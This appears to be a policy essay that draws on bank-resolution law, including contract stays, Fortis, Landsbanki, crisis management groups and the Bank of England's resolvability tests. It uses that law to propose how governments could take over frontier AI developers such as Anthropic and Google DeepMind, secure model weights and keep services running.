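The American government does not appear to have acquired a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early October 2026. In July OpenAI was considering giving it 5 percent, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI to give the same share. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* valued OpenAI's contribution at nearly $43 billion and noted that the public fund Altman had in mind would probably need an act of Congress. About three months later, Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as quoted by the cryptocurrency site CoinGape in *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

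A 5 percent stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no say over a dangerous model. It could even make officials less willing to stop a release, since the government would lose money when the share price fell.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales give half their stock to a public fund, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A commission of seven, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, points out that it would override company bylaws on issuing new shares. The plan is too broad and too vague as a way of controlling dangerous models, because the commission could intervene in any decision at any time, on grounds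 even less precise than those in the French decree.

### A contingent control right for AI

The following design is an illustration, and no government has proposed it in this form. Each large developer would issue one special share to a public agency. The share would pay no dividend, and the agency could not sell it. It would give the agency no rights until a defined event occurred. It would also have to bind whichever company in the group holds the model weights.

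| | Bond that converts at a capital ratio | Control share in an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The bank's capital ratio falls below a figure in the contract | A technical regulator certifies that a model has a capability named in the law and that the developer has failed to secure it |
| Decisions covered | None directly; bondholders become ordinary shareholders | Releasing the model, starting a larger training run, moving the weights, and selling or merging the AI business |
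| Duration | Permanent | 90 days, renewable on new written findings for up to a year |
| How it ends | It does not, though holders may sell their shares | An outside inspection finds the faults corrected, the time runs out, a court annuls it, or a full takeover replaces it |
| Who can challenge it | Bondholders and the bank, under the contract | The developer, its shareholders, and any foundation or trust that appoints its directors |

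The Belgian procedure would be enough for most of these decisions. The developer would notify the agency, and the decision would go ahead unless the agency objected in writing within perhaps seven days. The agency could object only for reasons connected with the certified danger. It could not use its veto on a release to demand cheaper access for the armed forces or changes to a model's political answers. The developer would, however, need permission before moving the weights, because nobody can reverse a copy.

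The agency can't use a veto to make managers repair anything. In the earlier example, where intruders had twice reached a developer's servers, the agency could block the model's release, but that wouldn't secure the weights. The share should therefore also let the agency appoint a security officer with full access and the authority to spend the company's money on specified repairs.

The time limit matters because temporary powers over a profitable and politically important company are easy to renew. After a year, the government would have to let the right lapse or meet the stricter test for a takeover. By then it would have useful evidence on whether any narrower measure could prevent the harm, which is one of the findings the test requires.

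A court would hear a challenge within 30 days, and the vetoes would stay in force while it decided. The vetoes are easier to justify than an immediate takeover, because the owners keep their shares and the existing products stay on sale. A developer whose release is wrongly delayed would lose money and perhaps its lead over a competitor, but the court can lift the veto, whereas it is hard to give bondholders their bonds back once their claims have become shares. The state could therefore activate a control share on weaker evidence than it would need to cancel anyone's property, which helps while capability tests are so unsettled.

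The bond is better in other respects. Investors choose to buy it and receive a higher interest rate for the risk, so they have a reason to watch the bank's accounts, and everyone else can treat a falling bond price as a warning. Nobody would trade the control share, so it would have no market price to watch. The people who know most about the model would often own stock that loses value if the regulator certifies the event, which would tempt them to hide what they know. Banks near a capital trigger are similarly tempted to make their accounts look better than they are, though accounts are easier to check than a model's capabilities. The law would need to protect employees who report a dangerous capability and punish managers who hide one.

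Enforcement is also harder than at a steel company. If U.S. Steel closed a plant without consent, the workers and the town would know the same day. An AI developer could train a larger model or copy its weights without any outsider noticing. The agency would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment in the data centres before the event, even though its share would give it no power over the company until then.

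## Keeping contracts in force during a takeover

A government that takes control of a company needs the company's suppliers, lenders and customers to keep dealing with it. Most of Lehman's trading partners left within weeks of its bankruptcy, and regulators spent much of the next decade making it harder for trading partners to leave another bank that way.

### Why Lehman's counterparties could leave

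Most derivatives trade under the Master Agreement, a standard contract written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body. If one party or a company that has guaranteed its trades goes bankrupt, the other party may end all the trades between them at once.

Suppose a bank owes a pension fund $50 million on one trade, and the fund owes the bank $30 million on another. If the bank fails, the fund values both trades at current prices and claims the $20 million difference. If the fund holds $15 million of the bank's collateral, it sells that and waits with the other creditors for the remaining $5 million.

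Congress exempted these termination rights from the bankruptcy stay because derivative prices can change by the hour. A fund that uses a swap to protect itself against rising interest rates can't wait months to learn whether it still has that protection. Terminating is sensible for each counterparty, but when thousands do so at once, the failing firm loses its own protection against price changes.

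### Stays of a day or two

Resolution laws make counterparties wait just long enough for officials to find a new home for the contracts.

| Where the stay applies | How long counterparties must wait | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A Title II receivership in the United States | Until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day | If the FDIC has moved the contract to a bridge company or another sound firm, the counterparty can't end it because of the failure. If not, it can |
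| A resolution in the European Union | Until midnight at the end of the business day after the authority publishes its notice | If the contract has moved, or bail-in has recapitalised the bank, only a new default lets the counterparty leave. Otherwise it can generally close out |
| The bankruptcy of an American bank's parent company, under ISDA's terms | Until 5 p.m. on the next business day or 48 hours after the filing, whichever is later | If another company has taken over the parent's guarantee, the counterparty must keep trading with the subsidiary. If not, it can leave |

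If the FDIC took over a firm on a Friday evening, its stay on terminating contracts would normally end at 5 p.m. on Monday. That is little time to sort through as many trades as Lehman had, but a longer stay would leave counterparties exposed to price changes for longer. The stay blocks only terminations caused by the failure, so a counterparty that doesn't get paid may still terminate. The FDIC must move all of a counterparty's contracts or none of them, which prevents it from moving only the profitable ones.

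A statutory stay binds everyone within reach of the enacting country's courts, whether or not they agreed to it. But if English law governs a contract, an English court might let a London fund terminate it despite a US stay. A contractual stay largely avoids this problem because the fund has agreed to respect the stay, and the court only has to enforce that agreement.

In 2014, 18 of the world's largest banks signed an ISDA protocol, which amended each bank's contracts with every other signatory. The banks agreed to respect stays on termination under one another's national laws. They also agreed to wait before terminating if a bank's American parent company entered ordinary bankruptcy, where the law imposed no stay on derivatives. A 2015 version added repurchase agreements and securities lending, both forms of short-term borrowing against collateral. Most fund managers did not sign because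 they felt unable to give up their clients' rights unless the law required it.

American regulators created that requirement indirectly in 2017, by forbidding the largest banks to trade on terms that lacked the stay. A covered bank's contracts must recognise the FDIC's powers and must restrict a counterparty's right to end a contract with one company in the group because another has failed. The recognition clause is unnecessary if the contract states that American law governs it and the counterparty is American, because the statute already binds both sides. The European Union added a similar requirement in 2019 for contracts governed by non-EU law.

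### Services that must last for months

A bank also needs its software, buildings and payment links after the first weekend. Title II restricts the companies that supply these more than it restricts derivative counterparties. For 90 days, with some exceptions, nobody may end an ordinary contract with the failed firm without the FDIC's consent. The receiver can also enforce a contract even if its terms allow the other side to terminate on insolvency.

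Regulators expect large banks to put similar terms in their important service contracts. The supplier agrees not to leave, suspend the service or raise the price because of a resolution, as long as the bank keeps paying. It also agrees to serve a bridge company or a buyer on the same terms. The limit on price increases matters because a supplier that nobody can quickly replace could otherwise demand almost any price.

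Many services come from inside the group and may never have had a proper contract. Some banks put the staff, software and property into a separate service company, which does no lending or trading and so should survive losses elsewhere. It charges each part of the group under a written agreement, so a part that officials sell can keep buying the service. The service company also needs its own money to pay wages and bills while its customers are in trouble. Britain requires liquid funds worth two months of overheads for this purpose. A bank can also pay an essential outside supplier in advance.

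### What the state would inherit from Anthropic

An AI developer's computing contracts can be far larger than a bank's service contracts. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to a September 2026 Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus (carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). About 80 percent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Four suppliers account for almost exactly that share: Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and the lessors of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom ($161.2 billion).

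The company has been listed on Nasdaq since 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then its disclosed purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This total runs to 2045, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figure. Some of it may never fall due, since Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the total also excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments with no fixed amount.

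A state that took over Anthropic would not have to pay $900 billion at once. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that payments to the three cloud companies fall due only as the companies deliver capacity. About $70.7 billion of the total is due in the year to September 2027, or nearly $6 billion a month. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, so a receiver could probably pay the first year's bill without public money. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, also nearly $6 billion a month, but it would shrink quickly if officials withdrew the main models from sale.

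Officials would not need much of this computing if they only wanted to keep the existing service running. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. Training, research and the company's own use of its models took at least 66 percent, and free access to Claude made up much of the rest. If the coming year's $70.7 billion were split the same way, about $47 billion would pay for work that a government might want to pause after a safety failure. Pausing it would save little, because Anthropic owes its largest suppliers the money anyway.

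A Common Dreams opinion article proposes a federal licence with a power to pause training or deployment "that no take-or-pay contract can override". A government can order a pause regardless of the contracts, but somebody still has to pay for the idle computers. Under Title II, the FDIC may drop contracts it considers burdensome, and it generally owes the other party only its direct losses. When it drops a lease, it owes little more than the rent up to that point.

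An AI receiver with the same power could pass large losses to suppliers and their lenders. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic in a $63 billion deal. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would have to cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a report in Fortune. Cancelling such leases might save public money at first but set off the spreading losses that resolution regimes are supposed to prevent.

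### Contracts that a takeover could end

A receiver would worry more about suppliers ending their contracts than about Anthropic's ability to leave, which is what "non-cancellable" mainly restricts. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless there is a default, but equipment leases often treat insolvency or the appointment of a receiver as a default. If the Broadcom leases do, the lessor could try to repossess the chips.

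Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, can end on 90 days' notice from March 2027. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. If SpaceX can also give this notice, it could end the agreement without citing the takeover, and a stay like those for derivatives would not prevent that. Title II's broader 90-day ban on ending contracts would prevent it, at least for a while.

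Some of the capacity has not been built yet. Nscale, a data centre company, has a contract with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion and has placed binding orders for some of the equipment. On 12 November it had no firm commitments for the financing the contract requires, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. A stay could keep this contract in force, but it couldn't make a bank lend money for an unfinished data centre whose main customer the government had just seized.

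Power contracts can last much longer than the chips. Some of Anthropic's run for 20 years and pass on fuel costs without a limit, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre provider's power purchases. Like Lehman's guarantees, this one could spread the trouble to another company. If the provider's power contract treats the guarantor's receivership as a default, putting Anthropic into receivership would put the provider in default.

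A developer may license data or software from others, and may let cloud companies offer its models to their customers. American courts often let the owner of a copyright or patent block the transfer of a non-exclusive licence to a new company. Moving the business to a bridge company could therefore lose a licence that would survive if officials took over the existing company instead.

Business customers usually pay for what they use, so even a customer who can't cancel can stop sending requests. Foreign companies might do this if they feared that another country's government could read their data. American law restricts the transfer of federal contracts without the government's consent, so the takeover authority would need consent from the defence and civilian agencies before it transferred their contracts. The government can also usually end such a contract for its own convenience.

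Insurance for directors and officers often stops covering new decisions after a change of control. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act does not let the receiver force these insurers to continue coverage. New managers would want coverage before making risky decisions about a dangerous model, so the government would probably have to provide it.

### Why a stay cannot hold staff

Although a court can order a company to keep supplying electricity, it won't order a researcher to keep working. Most American employees can resign at any time, and California, where many leading developers have their headquarters, voids most agreements not to join a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

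The authority could pay employees to stay and protect their shares so that the takeover did not cost them years of earnings. This might work after an insolvency, when the alternative is losing the job. It would work less well with employees who objected to the takeover itself, especially if competitors offered them the same work for more money. Confidentiality agreements would still bind those who left, but they would still know how the model works. The state therefore needs enough people of its own to run the existing models safely for a few weeks, even if it can't develop new ones.

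### Customers who depend on one model

Officials should decide how much continuity to secure based on who needs the model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI. Large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. A firm may know its own supplier but can't easily see that dozens of others depend on the same model.

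Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 addresses this kind of dependence by letting the Treasury designate a "critical third party", a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under joint rules that the financial regulators published in November 2024, a designated supplier must test its ability to withstand disruption, report serious incidents and plan for an orderly end to its services. The regulators can investigate it and give it directions.

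The regime was written with cloud companies in mind, but Shelby notes that commentators expect large AI companies to be designated too. An AI takeover authority could use it to identify which banks would suffer from an outage, but the regime gives no power to run the supplier or pay its bills. It also covers only services to the financial sector, so a hospital that relied on the same model would need separate protection.

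If millions of users left one developer in a day, its competitors might not have the computing capacity to serve them. In a November survey reported by Patience, a technology analyst, 62 percent of companies using Claude had work slowed or blocked by usage limits within 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. Some of these limits come from customers' payment plans, but others reflect a shortage of that capacity. The authority should therefore have a list of essential customers and serve them first.

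Those customers also need the same version of the model. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. Officials who swapped a dangerous model for a weaker one could cause this at a bank whose systems relied on the original, even while every monitor showed the service working. They should warn customers before the change and give them time to test the replacement, unless the danger is immediate.

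### A clause for AI developers

An AI law could combine the Title II ban with the terms in bank service contracts. The following clause is an illustration, and no government has enacted it:

1. No supplier, lender, landlord or licensor may end, suspend or reprice a contract with a developer because the government has taken it over or is considering doing so.
2. For the first 90 days, none of them may leave for any other reason without the authority's consent, unless the developer fails to pay for something delivered after the takeover and does not correct this within ten days.
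3. The authority may move a contract to a bridge company on the same terms. It must move the whole contract, including the duty to pay.
4. Within the 90 days, the authority must say which contracts it will keep. It may end the others but must compensate the supplier for direct losses, under a formula fixed in the law.
5. If the authority orders a supplier to switch off a model or stop a training run, the supplier does not breach its contract by obeying.
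6. Customers may leave under their ordinary terms. The authority must give essential customers notice before it withdraws or replaces a model, unless waiting would be dangerous.
7. A developer may not sign a major contract under foreign law unless the other side accepts these terms in writing.

The 90 days would be far too long for derivatives. A cloud company that still receives its normal price loses much less by waiting, although it may miss a better offer from another customer. Lenders would still object to the ban on repossessing chips, which lose value quickly, and would probably charge more to finance new data centres. Compensation would limit that increase but make the takeover more expensive for the state.

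The last provision copies the American approach of 2017, which regulates the banks and lets their foreign counterparties decide whether to trade on those terms. Existing contracts would need amendments, but far fewer than the derivatives market needed. Infobae names seven suppliers whose contracts with Anthropic total as much as $644 billion, so seven negotiations would cover most of the company's computing.

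## Takeovers that cross borders

Better supplier contracts would bind the companies that sign them, but not the governments of the countries where those companies operate. A foreign government can forbid a company on its territory from obeying a receiver, or seize the machines itself. When banks failed in several countries at once in autumn 2008, European governments quickly put their own citizens first.

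### Fortis and Landsbanki

Fortis was a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group with a large bank in Luxembourg. In 2007 it joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and a year later it was struggling to pay for its part. In the last week of September 2008, big clients withdrew their deposits and other banks stopped making it overnight loans. On 28 September the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into the group, but the joint plan lasted less than a week. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses, including the stake in ABN AMRO. Belgium then took almost full ownership of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75 percent of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

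The *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010), from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, found that the Belgian and Dutch supervisors had shared information for years and still disagreed about how serious and urgent Fortis's trouble was. Neither country's law let officials override the shareholders in an emergency. In December 2008 a Brussels court suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and ordered a shareholder vote on that sale and the two sales to governments. The shareholders at first refused, and a renegotiated sale closed only in May 2009.

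According to the Basel Committee, a basic reason for such splits is that national taxpayers pay for a rescue and no agreement sets out how countries should share the cost. Governments could act together when they did agree on shares. On 9 October 2008, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed the borrowing of another bank, Dexia, with Belgium covering 60.5 percent, France 36.5 percent and Luxembourg 3 percent.

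Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, accepted online deposits from British and Dutch customers under the name Icesave. Icesave was a branch of Landsbanki rather than a separate company. Iceland's authorities took control of Landsbanki on 7 October 2008. They soon moved Icelanders' deposits to a new state-owned bank and left Icesave customers with claims on the old one.

At 10 a.m. the next day, the British Treasury made *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008), which took effect ten minutes later and was laid before Parliament at noon. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 allowed the Treasury to do this without alleging terrorism, as long as it believed that a foreign government or foreign residents had harmed the British economy or were likely to. The freeze covered funds connected with Landsbanki, including those that the Icelandic government and its authorities held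 or controlled, so Britain was blocking the officials who were carrying out the takeover. JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008) put the frozen assets at nearly $4 billion. The Government of Iceland (2009) took legal advice on overturning the order, which the Treasury revoked later that year.

Landsbanki also owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank. Because Heritable was a British company, ministers could transfer its deposits to another bank without Iceland's cooperation, under the emergency statute they had used for Northern Rock.

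### Crisis management groups

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) responded by asking authorities to meet before a crisis. Its international standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), calls for a crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks. The home authority, in the parent company's country, runs the group. The other members come from the main host countries, where the bank has important subsidiaries or branches, and include supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities and finance ministries.

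Each group is supposed to have a written cooperation agreement for its bank. The agreement sets out who does what before and during a crisis, what information the members share and how they protect it. It also covers how the home authority will consult the hosts before it acts, and how the hosts will consult it before acting on their own.

Members of a crisis management group meet at least once a year, discuss the resolution plan and question the bank about obstacles to carrying it out, according to the FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021). Some groups have written "playbooks", which list the decisions each authority would have to take, the information it would need first and the people to call. In 2021 most groups had not tested their playbooks. According to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), many countries have since rehearsed funding shortages, valuations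 and crisis communication, and some authorities have run simulations together across borders.

A small country may depend heavily on a bank without being important enough to the bank to join its crisis management group. The FSB (2015) says such countries should still receive relevant information. During the 2023 bank failures, which tested the group for Credit Suisse among others, communication inside the groups generally worked, but authorities outside them had more trouble getting timely information. The FSB found that home authorities had little time during the crisis to arrange confidentiality with outsiders, and that few host countries had used a procedure, available since 2015, for establishing in advance that a foreign bank mattered to them.

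The bigger weakness is that a host country can still act alone. The model agreement reproduced in Better Regulation's *Essential Elements of Institution-Specific Cross-border Cooperation Agreements* (2024) contains only a "presumption in favour of cooperation". Under the FSB standard, a host may take its own measures in exceptional cases, such as when the home authority does not take enough account of the host's financial stability, as Britain could have argued about Iceland's handling of Landsbanki. The host should give notice and consult first, but it decides for itself whether the case is exceptional.

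The euro area later adopted a stronger remedy for cases like Fortis. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg now belong to the banking union, and if such a group failed today, the Single Resolution Board would draw up one resolution scheme for all of it. This required the three countries to give up some legal power, which governments outside the European Union have been unwilling to do.

### How one country recognises another's takeover

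A resolution authority's orders normally have legal force only in its own country. Another country can give them effect, which is called recognition, either by treating the orders as valid or by using its own powers to produce the same result, for example by transferring local property to the foreign authority's bridge company.

In the European Union, Articles 94 to 96 of *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) govern the resolution of banks from outside the Union. If the bank has subsidiaries in several member states, those states' authorities try to decide jointly whether to recognise the foreign takeover. In the banking union, the Single Resolution Board makes a recommendation to the national authorities. The European Banking Authority has explained that once the authorities recognise the takeover, they can stop local counterparties from ending contracts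 because of it.

Article 95, headed *Right to refuse recognition or enforcement of third-country resolution proceedings* (2020), lets the authorities refuse on any of five grounds:

- Recognition would harm financial stability in a member state.
- The authorities need to deal with the bank's local branch separately to achieve the aims of resolution.
- Local creditors, especially depositors, would get worse treatment than similar creditors in the bank's home country.
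- Recognition would have a material cost for the member state's public finances.
- The effects would be contrary to national law.

The third ground describes what happened to Icesave's savers. If the authorities refuse, they can resolve the local branch themselves.

Britain implemented the same rules in section 89H of the Banking Act 2009 and kept them after leaving the EU. With the Treasury's approval, the Bank of England may recognise a foreign takeover in full or in part, or refuse recognition on grounds similar to the EU's.

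The United States has no equivalent statute for foreign banks. Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a foreign insolvency official ask an American court to recognize a foreign proceeding, and the court can refuse if doing so would be "manifestly contrary" to American public policy. But Chapter 15 excludes foreign banks that have a branch in the United States. The regulator that licenses the branch can seize its assets and use them to pay the branch's own creditors first. Foreign authorities therefore depend on American regulators' goodwill and on contract terms such as the stays for derivatives. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) treats such terms as a stopgap until countries pass recognition laws, and as a supplement afterwards.

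None of this would help much with an AI developer. The European and British rules apply to banks and investment firms. Chapter 15 covers ordinary companies, but only in proceedings about insolvency or the adjustment of debts, so it would not cover a solvent developer that a foreign government took over on safety grounds.

### The foreign parts of an AI developer

Some foreign operations would still follow a home-state order without any recognition. Courts in most countries apply the law of the place where a company is incorporated to decide who may act for it. If the American government lawfully replaced the directors of an American developer, the new directors could generally give instructions to its foreign subsidiaries. Moving foreign property to a bridge company is harder, because a local court has to accept the new owner. Keeping the existing company and changing who runs it is therefore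 simpler for operations abroad.

The table applies this reasoning to an American developer.

| Foreign part | What an American order could reach alone | Where it would need the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a foreign data centre run by an American cloud company | The cloud company could stop the model and delete the copy remotely | If local law forbids the company to obey, or local police hold the servers |
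| A data centre that a foreign company owns | The developer could stop sending it new models and revoke its access keys | To enter the building, confirm a deletion or keep the power on |
| A research office | New directors could cut the office off from the weights | If foreign-investment law requires approval for the change of control, or staff refuse to hand over equipment |
| Foreign investors | The order could suspend their votes in the American company | Not at first, though they might claim compensation under an investment treaty |
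| Foreign customers | The developer could restrict or switch off the service | To collect unpaid bills |

The United States already uses cloud companies in this way. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over stored communications, even those on servers abroad. But under the European Union's data protection law, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the law allows transfers on some other grounds. A provider could therefore break European law by giving an American receiver the user records stored in Frankfurt. Deleting a copy of the weights there would raise fewer privacy problems than moving the records to the United States.

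The second row is likely to matter more as developers build abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. An American receiver could give orders to OpenAI and Oracle, but only Emirati officials could use force at the site.

It is unclear which country would count as Google DeepMind's home. Its parent company, Alphabet, is American, but the laboratory's headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. If both countries had takeover laws, the United States could take control through Alphabet while Britain took control of the British company that employs the London staff. As with Fortis, each government would have a plausible claim to part of the business.

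### What a host state would want in return

When Britain froze Landsbanki's assets, it kept a share of a limited pool of money for its own savers. A host state that seized a server holding model weights would get a complete working copy of the model. If the takeover followed an insolvency, that copy might be useful, because local customers could keep their service. If the model was dangerous, a second government would hold it, and the home state would have failed to contain it. Bank law tolerates hosts that act alone because the usual result is a smaller recovery for everyone else. In a safety takeover, a single uncooperative host could defeat the purpose, so the home state would have to offer hosts more for their cooperation than a bank authority does.

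Continued access would probably be the first priority. A foreign hospital that depends on the model would fear, as Icesave depositors did, that the home state would put its own people first. The FSB standard forbids discrimination against creditors by nationality. An AI agreement could similarly promise essential customers in every member country the same notice before a shutdown and the same priority if computing power ran short. The home state would find this promise hard to keep during a shortage.

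Host governments would also want enough information to judge whether the danger was real. They might suspect that the home government wanted the model for its armed forces and was using safety as an excuse. Test results would help, but a full account of a dangerous capability could teach others how to reproduce it. Two or three experts with security clearance from each host could inspect the results at a secure site without taking copies.

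The hosts' request for a share in decisions is the hardest to grant, because a committee of governments can't secure model weights within hours. The home state could act alone for the first few days and then consult the hosts on whether to restart the model, sell the company or move its research. Hosts can put pressure on a home state that ignores them. China restricted exports of chips made by Nexperia after the Dutch government intervened in the company in 2025, and a country with data centres could cut off their power.

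A recognition law for AI could divide orders in the same way. For example, a host state would have to enforce within hours any order to stop a model, freeze its weights or preserve records, and could refuse only if the order would endanger life or essential services. If the home state asked it to hand over weights, equipment or user data, the host would have more time and could refuse on grounds closer to those in Article 95. The host could later lift a freeze that proved unjustified, but it could not undo a transfer of weights.

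### A crisis management group for Google DeepMind

No group of this kind appears to exist for any AI developer. If one were set up for Google DeepMind, the American takeover authority would chair it, once Congress had created that authority. The other American members would be the Treasury, a cybersecurity agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government. Britain would send its AI Security Institute, its National Cyber Security Centre and the officials who review foreign investment. The European Union's AI Office would join, along with any member state where Google kept frontier weights. Countries whose only connection was heavy use of the models, perhaps Japan, could be observers, since observers helped to spread information in some of the banks' groups.

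*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a study of nine policy areas, offers some guidance on what the members should share. It finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of computing providers, and weaker or mixed benefits in areas such as data privacy and the distribution of chips. The developer's living will would already cover the weights, the known dangers and the essential customers, so each host could receive the parts that concern it. Every member would learn which countries hold copies of the weights, but only the home authority and the host concerned would know the exact locations. The group would also need to know which official in each country can order a data centre to stop running a model, and under which law.

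A rehearsal could start on a Friday evening in Washington with a report that intruders have copied a model. Each member would stop a harmless test model on its territory and record how long this took. The group would then practise withdrawing the real model from a list of customers. It would have less than a full weekend, because Monday's business begins in Tokyo while it is still Sunday evening in Washington. Bank authorities have noticed the same problem, since markets in some host countries open before those in the home country.

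Rehearsals would not make the members agree about the danger. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors knew each other well but reached different conclusions from bank data, which are easier to interpret than capability tests. The group also could not decide who would pay if the model stayed off for months, or force a government to give up a copy of the weights. Members could settle some of this in a treaty with fixed shares of the cost, as the three governments did for Dexia, but they would probably have to agree before anyone knew which country stood to lose most.

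### The institutes' network and the US–China channel

The nearest thing to a standing group is the network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members have jointly tested models and compared methods, which would help a takeover group agree on what a test result means. But the network is organised around research, not one developer, and most of its members cannot order a company to do anything. It has no role in recognising a takeover, and China is not a member.

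On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a separate arrangement with China, comprising a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

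An incident channel could be very useful on the day of a takeover. Chinese officials who saw American agents enter a leading laboratory might conclude that the United States was preparing to use its models as weapons, and a prompt explanation could calm them. The channel could also carry a warning that thieves had copied the weights. But a warning would not oblige the other government to delete a stolen copy or let anyone check that it had. Neither government would be likely to tell the other where its developers keep their weights, which is among the first things a crisis management group would need to know.

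An American takeover plan should specify which official would contact Beijing and when. A message sent before the weights were secure could leak and warn the developer, while one sent hours after they were secured would reach officials who had already seen the news.

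## Making a firm ready for takeover

A government can ask foreign officials to freeze a model only if it knows which servers hold the model. Bank authorities also need facts about a failing bank within days, and a living will (the bank's plan for its own failure) written a year earlier may not contain them. Regulators have therefore moved from reading these plans to testing whether banks can produce the facts and carry out the steps in the plans.

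### The British tests

The Bank of England introduced its Resolvability Assessment Framework in 2019. It requires three outcomes. A bank must have enough money to absorb its losses and keep paying its bills during a resolution. It must keep serving customers while the authority takes over and restructures it. Its managers must also be able to coordinate the work and explain it to staff, customers and markets. Eight barriers could prevent this:

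- **Money:** too little debt available for bail-in, slow valuations, and poor forecasts of cash needs.
- **Continuity:** financial contracts that end early, services that stop, lost access to payment and settlement systems, and no workable plan for restructuring.
- **Coordination:** weak management, governance and communication.

The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022) gave the first public findings, which covered eight banks. Three had "shortcomings", which might complicate a resolution, and six had less serious matters to improve. The Bank of England did not give banks a pass or fail, and it relied on what they reported about their own abilities rather than testing those abilities directly.

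For the next round, the Bank of England set timed tasks. In one, described in its *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024), each bank had 24 hours to forecast its cash needs over 180 days. The banks did this on two dates in late 2023, assuming they entered resolution on day 90 the first time and day 65 the second. A bank that had prepared only one forecast would have struggled with the change.

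This time only Standard Chartered had a shortcoming, in its restructuring plans, according to a Reuters story carried by XM. But the closer look also uncovered problems that the 2022 review had not. The accuracy of the banks' data varied substantially, and some banks were slow to work out which assets they could legally pledge for a loan. Barclays still had not shown that it could produce valuations in time, a problem left over from 2022. Banks that had run live drills with their directors generally did better, though well-run banks may also be more likely to hold drills.

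A third assessment is under way, and the Bank of England plans to publish the findings on 10 June 2027. *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (2026), a letter from Ruth Smith, the head of the Bank's resolution directorate, describes harder tests. Banks get 48 hours to produce the data for a bail-in. The Bank of England chooses the date the data must cover and avoids month-ends, so that banks cannot reuse a month-end report. Banks also get two weeks to list ways of restructuring themselves, after which the Bank of England picks a difficult option and asks for a detailed plan within four weeks. The tests share a single crisis scenario, and Smith told banks to consider adding staff shortages and computer failures to it.

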